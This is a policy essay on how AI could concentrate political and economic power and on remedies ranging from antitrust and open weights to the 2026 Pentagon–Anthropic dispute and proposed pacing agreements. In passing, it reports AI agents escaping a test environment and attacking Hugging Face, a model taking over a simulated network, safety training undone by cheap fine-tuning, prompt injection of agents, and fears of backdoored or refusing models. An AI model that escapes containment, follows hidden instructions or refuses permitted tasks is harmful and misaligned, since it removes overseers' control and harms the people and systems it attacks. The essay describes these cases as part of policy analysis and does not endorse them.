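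People can have political influence without producing anything. OECD governments spend about 8% of national output on public pensions, partly because pensioners vote and workers expect to become pensioners. Drago and Laine's first reason for investing in people could therefore disappear while the second remains, as long as elections still decide who governs.

### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if nobody tried to take it from them. They think economies, governments and culture have served human interests partly because none of them could work without people.

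On one account, automated businesses could gain political power through decisions that may each be sensible for whoever makes them. Competition would push companies to automate, because those that kept human staff would have higher costs. As wages fell, ordinary customers would have less influence over what companies produce. Governments would come to rely on taxes from automated businesses, which would gain more influence over the rules and could use it to make automation easier. AI would also produce more of the news and advice that people would need to recognise the problem.

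History partly supports this. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies for the world wars increased taxes on the rich much more than others. Governments that needed millions of soldiers had to offer something in return. But rights and benefits can evidently last for decades after a government stops needing people as soldiers. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and most of Europe did so after the Cold War, yet average public social spending in OECD countries rose from about 15% of national output in 1980 to about 20% in 2019. However, these governments still needed people as workers, and AI might replace both soldiers and workers.

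The least certain step is that voters and shareholders would keep their legal rights but fail to use them. One reason they might not use them, according to Kulveit and colleagues, is that a country that slowed automation to protect its people could fall behind others. That pressure is real, but a country with a large lead could give up some growth without falling behind, and so could a group of countries that acted together.

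### What a company lacks

A company that controlled the whole AI market would still have no army, courts or power to tax. Even the East India Company, which had an army, lost its territory to the British government in 1858 after a major rebellion. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from going public two days before trading was due to begin. The share sale would have been the largest in history. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised the regulators.

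Democratic governments can also act against companies, though courts may stop them. President Truman seized America's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic refused the US military's terms for using Claude, and the government tried to punish it. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

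That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing laws did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", treating it as a danger to national security, and cut it off from the department and its partners. He also raised the possibility of treating Anthropic as essential instead, by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

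Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with it. The Pentagon formally named it a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed its chief executive that they were "very close" to a deal.

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond first. Michael had warned in a memo that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors", a version of the hidden-loyalty problem. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could alter Claude or shut it down once the military had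 installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models.

A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law 2–1 in September. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. It said Anthropic's motives did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor openly enforcing its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

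On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not ruled on the request by early December.

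The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' work for it, but the September ruling doesn't cover the rest of the government. On 20 November Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). But its forces had used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

The government did less damage to Anthropic than it threatened. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, a tiny fraction of Anthropic's revenue. The order to all military contractors was far more dangerous because it could have driven away large commercial customers, but Lin ruled it illegal. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, yet in November investors valued it at more than $1 trillion.

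Anthropic had little power over the military either. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. If each supplier has a 70% chance of refusing a request and they decide independently, a government with one supplier has a 30% chance of finding one that accepts. With four suppliers, the chance rises to 76%. Competition reduces any one company's power over the government, but it also makes a company's refusal a weaker check on what the government does.

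Other suppliers may impose limits too. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a memo to staff, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the safeguards OpenAI announced in February "safety theater." Outsiders can't tell how much the two companies' terms differ in practice without seeing the contracts.

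In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, defends the Pentagon's position. He argues that an armed force can't plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Letting companies decide also raises a democratic objection, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But soldiers and officials are mostly unelected too, and their refusal has protected democracies.

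### Lobbying and election money

Companies can also try to influence elections and legislation. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, while Meta spent about $24 million. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that opposes strict state AI laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

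These sums are small compared with the roughly $9 billion that candidates and groups spent on the 2022 congressional elections, but a few million dollars can matter a great deal in a primary for a single seat. Fairshake, a group funded by cryptocurrency companies, spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's 2024 Senate primary, which she lost. It is hard to know whether the spending caused her loss. Other politicians may also have softened their views to avoid similar attacks, but spending records wouldn't show that.

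AI companies don't always get what they want. Several large technology companies supported a measure meant to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop it. President Trump then pursued a similar goal by executive order that December. Companies and the government can strengthen each other, and a leading developer allied with a president would be more dangerous than either alone, because the developer could supply the AI and the president the legal authority and armed force.

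### Slow adoption and rival powers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades. They distinguish between improving a model, building useful products with it, and reorganising work around those products. Electricity took decades to substantially raise factory productivity because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and many people to move into supervising it. If they are right, rulers would keep needing people for a long time, and voters would have time to respond.

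The US military gave its staff chatbots almost immediately, but it has fielded autonomous drones and vessels far more slowly than it planned. A commander with a chatbot still needs soldiers, so for the roles that matter most in a coup, this evidence mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Surveillance could be an exception, because a government can add AI to cameras and phone records it already has.

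Power is also divided among many groups. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records. So did retired senior military officers, civil-liberties groups and 149 former judges. Such opposition can slow a government down, but it relies on officials obeying the courts, and AI officials loyal only to the president might not obey them.

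Citizens can use AI to defend themselves against the government. Someone who can't afford a lawyer can get help drafting an appeal, and a journalist can search thousands of government documents in an afternoon. The help is unreliable, and judges have caught hundreds of filings that cited cases AI had invented. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but they would not give citizens a police force or the phone records a government holds. The government would therefore still have more power, even if citizens had equal access to AI.

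## Who has a say in governing AI when a few actors hold it?

Citizens who can't match their government's police, and countries that can't match America's computing power, can still influence the rules for AI in three ways. Decision-makers may consult them. The law may give them a vote or a veto on some decisions. Or they may have bargaining power because they can withhold something the decision-makers need, such as work, money or machines.

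Concentration in AI weakens a government's bargaining power before it affects its formal powers. Suppose a government wants a foreign AI developer to pass a safety test that costs $300 million, and the developer makes $1 billion a year in profit from the country. The developer would rather pay than leave, but it can still threaten to leave, and the government then has to consider what the country would lose. If three other developers offer models that are almost as good, the loss might be $100 million a year, and the government can stand firm. If no other model comes close, the loss might be $20 billion, and the government will probably drop the test, even though it has the same laws, vote at the United Nations and invitations to consultations as in the first case.

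A government whose country needs a foreign developer's AI still has the legal right to ban the developer but is unlikely to use it. The developer may keep consulting the government and even take its advice, but only for as long as it wants to. Legal rights are easier to enforce against a domestic company, because courts can fine it or seize its property no matter how much the country needs its product.

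### Who decided what in 2026

| Channel | Who took part | What is binding |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September | President Trump and the leaders of six companies | Nothing |
| US–China AI dialogue, September | The two governments | Nothing a court could enforce |
| UN Security Council briefing, September | The council's 15 members and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and 27 governments | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers of general-purpose models |
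| California's SB 53, in force since January | State legislature and governor | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | State legislature and governor | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois employment law, in force since January | State legislature and governor | Workers can bring discrimination claims |

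Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

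According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor and sets no testing method, and the companies will work out standards among themselves. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and help write the audit rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of gap a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave this gap.

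Several of the same companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden in 2023, and their record on those gives some idea of what to expect. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, but the average was 53%, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. Some may have done more than they disclosed.

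The United States and China agreed in September to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Both governments said the next exchange would be in November, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They did not specify which incidents would trigger a warning or what each side would have to share (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)). Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

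In November, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Other countries would benefit if the two leaders kept this promise, but those countries have no way to check whether they do. In China's account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control.

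The United Nations gives every country a vote, but that vote gives them little power over the leaders in AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, over American opposition. The panel can publish findings but can't require anything. On 23 September Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Security Council, the Associated Press reported. The council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them. Trump said in Shenzhen that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*).

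The European Union has the strongest legal powers over foreign developers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order changes and, as a last resort, withdraw a model from the European market. A fine of 3% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would be about $138 million. But the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, after companies and several governments complained about cost and missing technical standards.

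California requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. New York will require reports within 72 hours. Its legislature originally passed fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down to $1 million after heavy lobbying by technology companies. Anthropic earned about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. These laws probably matter less for their fines than for the information they produce, including the kind of incident reports that Triolo thinks a US–China channel would need.

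Illinois regulates employers instead of developers. Employers must tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and they may not use it in ways that discriminate. This gives workers a legal claim, but only over employment decisions. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so some may not survive.

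### What other countries can withhold

Almost no country can achieve full independence in AI, defined as control over every layer of production from chips to models, according to *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026). The study was produced for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs in cooperation with Austria's defence ministry. Money alone can't quickly buy the scarcest inputs, such as expertise. Späth cites an estimate that fewer than 1,000 people in the world can build and improve frontier models.

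By this definition the United States isn't independent either, since it relies on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories. Späth treats the United States and China as exceptions because they can realistically compete for the lead. He advises other countries to choose whom they depend on, spread the risk and negotiate terms. They can negotiate over computing and talent, where several suppliers compete, but they must accept a sole supplier's terms or go without.

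Open-weight models make this dependence less serious, because being a few months behind the leading models hardly matters for most of what a government wants to do. But Späth warns that countries relying on open-weight models could be stranded if leading developers managed to stop distillation. A government would keep the models it had already downloaded, but these would gradually fall behind.

Some countries have something to bargain with.

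- **Chip equipment.** The Netherlands can refuse export licences for ASML's machines. But the machines contain American parts, so the United States can restrict them too, and American pressure helped persuade the Dutch to limit sales to China.
- **Fabrication.** Taiwan has TSMC, but it depends on the United States for weapons, so it could hardly threaten to cut off American customers.
- **Energy and money.** The United Arab Emirates is building a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American companies. It supplies land, power and investment, but the chips need American export licences.
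- **Data.** Ukraine has given more than 100 defence companies in allied countries access to over two million hours of combat drone footage, Späth reports. No country at peace can produce anything similar.
- **Market access.** The EU has about 450 million fairly rich consumers, so most developers would rather follow its rules than leave.

An agreement with the United States doesn't guarantee a country access to American technology. On 15 November Singapore joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. The next day the US Commerce Department announced that it would require licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using the chips remotely. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump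 and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. An American cloud company can therefore build a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean one can.

### Middle powers acting together

Middle powers such as Canada, Japan and Brazil could gain influence by making the same demands of AI developers. Suppose ten countries each bring a developer $100 million a year in profit, and a safety test costs $300 million a year. If one country demands the test, the developer saves $200 million by leaving. If all ten demand the same test, the developer would lose $1 billion by leaving and only $300 million by complying. But if each country insists on its own version, the tests cost $3 billion and the developer leaves all ten countries. A joint demand works only if the countries agree on a common standard.

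PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that middle powers make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release safety tests and independent audits. They also suggest that these countries share laboratories and incident reports, and agree on limits before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but that together they can keep a real choice of technology.

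Middle powers have so far produced mostly statements. Norway and Finland led 20 countries and the EU in calling for controls on frontier models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). The group includes democracies such as Canada and Australia as well as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Canada and the EU have separately proposed an "Alliance for the Future" covering supply chains, defence and critical minerals. *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) argues that a charter for middle powers should include AI governance.

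Each member of such a coalition would be tempted to drop the test, because it could then attract developers' investment while still benefiting from the safety work that the other members had forced developers to do. The United States could also punish members. Trump has already suggested that closer ties between Canada and the EU could be a "hostile act" and threatened Europe with tariffs (Arab News' *Carney, top EU official push Canada associate membership*).

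Britain did not join the statement by the 20 countries. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans instead to put AI first when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to elbalad.news' *كندا*. He wants independent experts to test the most advanced models and developers to disclose the risks they find. The G20 includes the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either can block an agreement. A coalition without those two countries could agree on stricter rules but would have to enforce them through its markets.

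Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, argues that private companies are already writing the rules of the AI era, so middle powers are seeking influence over the wrong people. The White House accord fits her view, since six companies will develop the standards for their own audits. Europe's fines and the American chip rules don't fit it, because governments imposed both on companies that didn't want them.

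### Asking the public

Several companies and governments have asked ordinary people how AI should behave, usually without promising to follow the answers.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the statements with the broadest support into a set of principles and trained an experimental model on them. About half of the principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model did about as well as a comparison model on language and maths tests and showed less bias across nine social categories. Anthropic did not adopt the public's principles as a whole, but it later added one on respect for disability rights to the rules for Claude.

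OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to design methods of public consultation. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge chatbot answers and compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The judgments mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some wording and declined or postponed other changes. In both companies' experiments, the company chose the questions and decided which answers to act on.

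Citizens' assemblies bring together people chosen by lot, give them time to hear experts, and ask them for recommendations. Belgium held a 60-member assembly on AI over three weekends in early 2024, while it chaired the EU's council of ministers. EU negotiators had reached a deal on the AI Act two months before the assembly first met, so its members could influence only later policy.

Taiwan's assembly had a clearer effect. In March 2024 the government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, and about 450 people then discussed online scams and faked videos. In July the legislature passed a law that requires platforms to verify advertisers and can make the platforms liable for victims' losses. The assembly may have shaped the law more than it caused it, because the government already wanted to act against scams, but the participants were advising people who could write their advice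 into law.

### Is wide participation too slow or uninformed?

The EU AI Act is the best example for people who think wide participation takes too long. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament and the member governments then had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. Some of the act's main duties will begin more than six years after the proposal, while the best AI model changes every few weeks, so a rule aimed at one kind of system may be out of date before it applies.

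Legislatures can avoid part of this delay by voting on goals and letting an agency handle the details. The Commission, for example, doesn't need a new law each time it wants to test a model. Small groups can also be slow. The US–China incident channel needed only two leaders' agreement but had no start date when they announced it.

The other objection is that most people know too little about AI to govern it. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues more generally that uninformed voters impose their mistakes on everyone else. A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet shows when this is a problem. If 61 people decide a yes-or-no question by majority and each independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, the majority is right about 22% of the time. Adding more people makes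 the majority more reliable in the first case and less reliable in the second.

Citizens' assemblies try to create the first case by giving members information before they decide. But the organisers choose the experts, and if members all hear the same misleading talk, their errors are no longer independent. An assembly can reduce this risk by letting opposing sides choose some of the speakers.

Many questions about AI have no technical answer. An engineer can estimate the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon, but has no special authority to decide how much risk other people should accept for cheaper software. Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion, which had 99 members and was chaired by a judge, shows that ordinary people can handle a difficult moral question. In 2017, 64% of the members who voted favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. A year later,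 66% of voters in a referendum chose to remove the constitutional ban. The referendum came about 18 months after the assembly first met. A process that long would be far too slow for decisions about a cyberattack, but it could be used to decide whether police may use facial recognition.

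## What could keep AI power dispersed, and at what cost?

Citizens' assemblies can influence the rules for AI without changing who owns the models, chips and data centres. Competition law and public spending can change ownership more directly. But a policy that spreads powerful AI more widely also makes it available to more people who would misuse it, so dispersal and safety often conflict.

### Mergers and shared ownership

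Merger control can stop companies from buying suppliers and rivals. It hasn't covered several AI deals in which a company hired a start-up's staff and licensed its technology, because such deals usually don't count as mergers. A law could treat them as mergers, but founders would then lose one way of selling a company that can't afford to keep going, and investors might be less willing to fund the next start-up.

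Regulators could also make Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell their stakes in AI developers. A sale would restore Amazon's full incentive to take customers from Anthropic, but Anthropic would still have to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud and more than $100 billion on Google's. A general ban on such investments could hurt newcomers most, because a developer without revenue may need a cloud company that invests partly by providing computing, while Anthropic can now raise money from the public. Banning exclusive supply terms would address some of the harm without cutting off the funding.

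American judges have recently preferred rules of conduct to break-ups. On 2 September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to make Google sell its advertising exchange, although she had ruled its monopoly illegal. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), she ordered Google to stop favouring its own tools in bidding, connect them to an open industry standard and let publishers export their data. A monitor will check compliance for six years.

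In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) favor leaving the market for AI models alone for now, even if some market power builds up. They argue that the hope of temporary monopoly profits encourages innovation, as patents do, and that price controls would be especially harmful. But a patent expires and its owner has to publish the invention, while a dominant AI developer can keep its methods secret indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib also deliberately leave out chips, cloud computing and integration between them, so their argument has little bearing on cross-holdings.

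### Leaving an agent and getting access to inputs

Portability and interoperability rules make it easier for users to switch suppliers. A portability rule for personal agents could require a supplier to hand over everything its agent has learned about a user, including its inferences, in a form that a rival can use. An interoperability rule could let the rival's agent, with the user's permission, read the user's email and send messages. The Digital Markets Act's record on phones suggests that such rights do little unless the rival also offers something better or cheaper.

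The main drawback is weaker security. A thief who tricked someone into approving a data transfer would get years of private information at once. Agents can also follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page, so an email company required to accept every agent would let in some that attackers could easily hijack. Email companies have an interest in exaggerating this danger, which is a reason to let an independent body decide which agents are safe enough to connect.

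A non-discrimination rule would stop a cloud company or model developer from giving its own products better terms than it gives competitors. The United States imposed such a rule on railways in 1887. Non-discrimination is hardest to apply when supply runs short. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips, its own laboratory wants 80,000 and outside developers want 120,000. Sharing in proportion to demand would give the laboratory 40,000 and the outside developers 60,000. This would help rivals but give the company less reason to build the next data centre.

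A model developer must be able to refuse dangerous customers, but it could use that as an excuse to refuse competitors. The rule would have to make the developer publish its reasons for refusing a customer and allow an appeal.

### Public computing and shared profits

Publicly funded computing lowers the fixed cost of entering the AI market. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia chips that opened in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about that much on computing every six days. Machines of this size let universities train small models and study larger ones, but they can't support another frontier developer. A government that paid for enough computing to support one would also decide who used it, and could favour its allies.

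Profit sharing spreads the money from AI without changing who controls it. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous future profits. Under their illustrative schedule, a company gives away nothing until its profits reach 0.1% of world output. It then gives away 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with $2 trillion in profits would give away $209 billion.

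Such a promise is easy to make while the profits look unlikely, but the company may drop it before they arrive. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap in 2025, before it had limited any payout, and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26% instead.

A tax would be harder to escape, though it would mainly benefit countries where the company pays tax. Anthropic has proposed public measures including capital accounts and wage insurance, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Recipients of the money would depend less on their employers but would gain no say in what the AI does.

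### Open weights

Open-weight models spread capability itself. They limit what a leading developer can charge, and no supplier can switch them off. Goldstein and Salib argue that AI is not a natural monopoly, partly because of competition from such models. They also argue that matching the best model six months late is cheap, partly because capability rises slowly with spending. If errors fall by a fifth with each tenfold increase in training spending, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget makes only 25% more errors.

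Better training methods also help followers, but probably not enough to make six-month-old capability cheap to reproduce. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, waiting six months reduces the computing needed by about 40%. Larger savings would have to come from other sources, such as published research, distillation and avoiding the leader's failed experiments. Leading developers can restrict publication and distillation, so followers may not keep up indefinitely, though Goldstein and Salib expect them to.

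The drawback of open weights is that nobody can recall a model after its release, and its safeguards are easy to remove. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could adapt, by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same, and the developer can't block them.

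Leicht warns in *Locked Down* that open models will eventually pose the risks that frontier models pose today unless governments intervene. But the companies calling for intervention would benefit from it. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute thinks many of their safety concerns are sincere, but points out that cheap open models threaten their business (Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*).

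A government could allow open release by default and delay it for models that independent testers find unusually dangerous. The delay would give defenders some months to fix the flaws such a model can find. But it would also protect closed developers from competition, and it would achieve little if developers in other countries released similar models.

### Restricting the strongest tools

Some developers restrict access to their most dangerous models. Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a consortium that uses it to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, but a small group of testers can use the model's full hacking abilities.

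Restricted release gives members a head start on defense, but also an advantage over their competitors. A bank with access can repair its systems before a rival knows it has the same flaws. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that a ProMarket analysis in April argued that Glasswing might break antitrust law, and noted that AI companies had overstated security risks before to justify keeping models private. In this case the danger was real, since Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network in the British government's tests. The danger justifies limiting access, but not letting Anthropic alone choose who gets it.

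A fairer arrangement would share the tool's benefits beyond the members who can use it. It could require members to report every flaw to whoever maintains the software, so that non-members also get the repair. A public body could choose members by published criteria and end the restriction once comparable models are freely available. That might not take long, since the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the frontier.

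### Slowing down together

A joint slowdown is the hardest case to judge, because the same agreement could prevent a disaster or protect a cartel. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers then signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

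On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress so that work on safety could keep up. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes his three steps:

- Each developer gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
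- Developers in democratic countries agree on common limits. For instance, a model that could break into software on its own would have to pass certain safety tests before its developer continued. The limits could also cover computing, training methods and the use of AI to improve AI.
- Governments seek similar agreements with non-democratic countries.

The case for acting together is that a developer that slows alone may lose its customers without making the world much safer. Suppose two developers share a market worth $100 billion, and a developer that races while the other slows gets 90% of it. Each also counts the danger as a loss of $10 billion if both slow, $35 billion if only one slows and $40 billion if neither does. The table shows what one developer earns after subtracting that loss.

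| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | $40bn | −$25bn |
| Developer races | $55bn | $10bn |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both slowed. Now suppose there is no danger, but slowing saves each developer $20 billion in training costs. If both slow, each gets $70 billion instead of $50 billion, and their customers get worse models. Each would still be tempted to race alone for $90 billion. The companies would want an agreement to slow in both cases, so their wanting one doesn't show that it is good for anyone else.

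American antitrust law makes such agreements risky. The Sherman Act bans competitors from unreasonably restraining trade, and courts treat a bare agreement to limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits. Safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. Holland & Knight's lawyers say that a court would take a very different view if companies invested jointly in safety research but each set its own development schedule.

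Amodei therefore asked the government to mediate or to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). By 7 October, AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

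Many critics see this as a bid for protection from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the exemption request "a ruse" and offers another way to structure safety talks. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei wanted to slow the race while his company was winning it.

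In a post printed in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves, since they had a "duopoly" at the frontier. OpenAI did pause some training after the July attack, so a developer can slow alone at least briefly. But two companies that dominate a market still have to worry about each other. Sacks also suggested that they "agree not to build" superintelligence, but antitrust law puts that kind of agreement at risk.

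On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down. They rely heavily on the companies' public support for Amodei's essay. That support may not amount to an agreement, and the subscribers may struggle to prove harm. Legal 500 reports that Judge Rita Lin recently dismissed a different case against Google because the plaintiffs had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available.

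### Ways to slow without a cartel

The government could oversee talks between developers and bar discussion of prices, customers and release dates. Companies could also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business-review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge it. The department is reportedly considering new guidance, and its 2014 statement with the FTC on sharing information about cyber threats is a possible model. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that guidance binds only the agencies, so customers could still sue. Guidance would also suit sharing information about flaws and incidents better than an agreement on pace.

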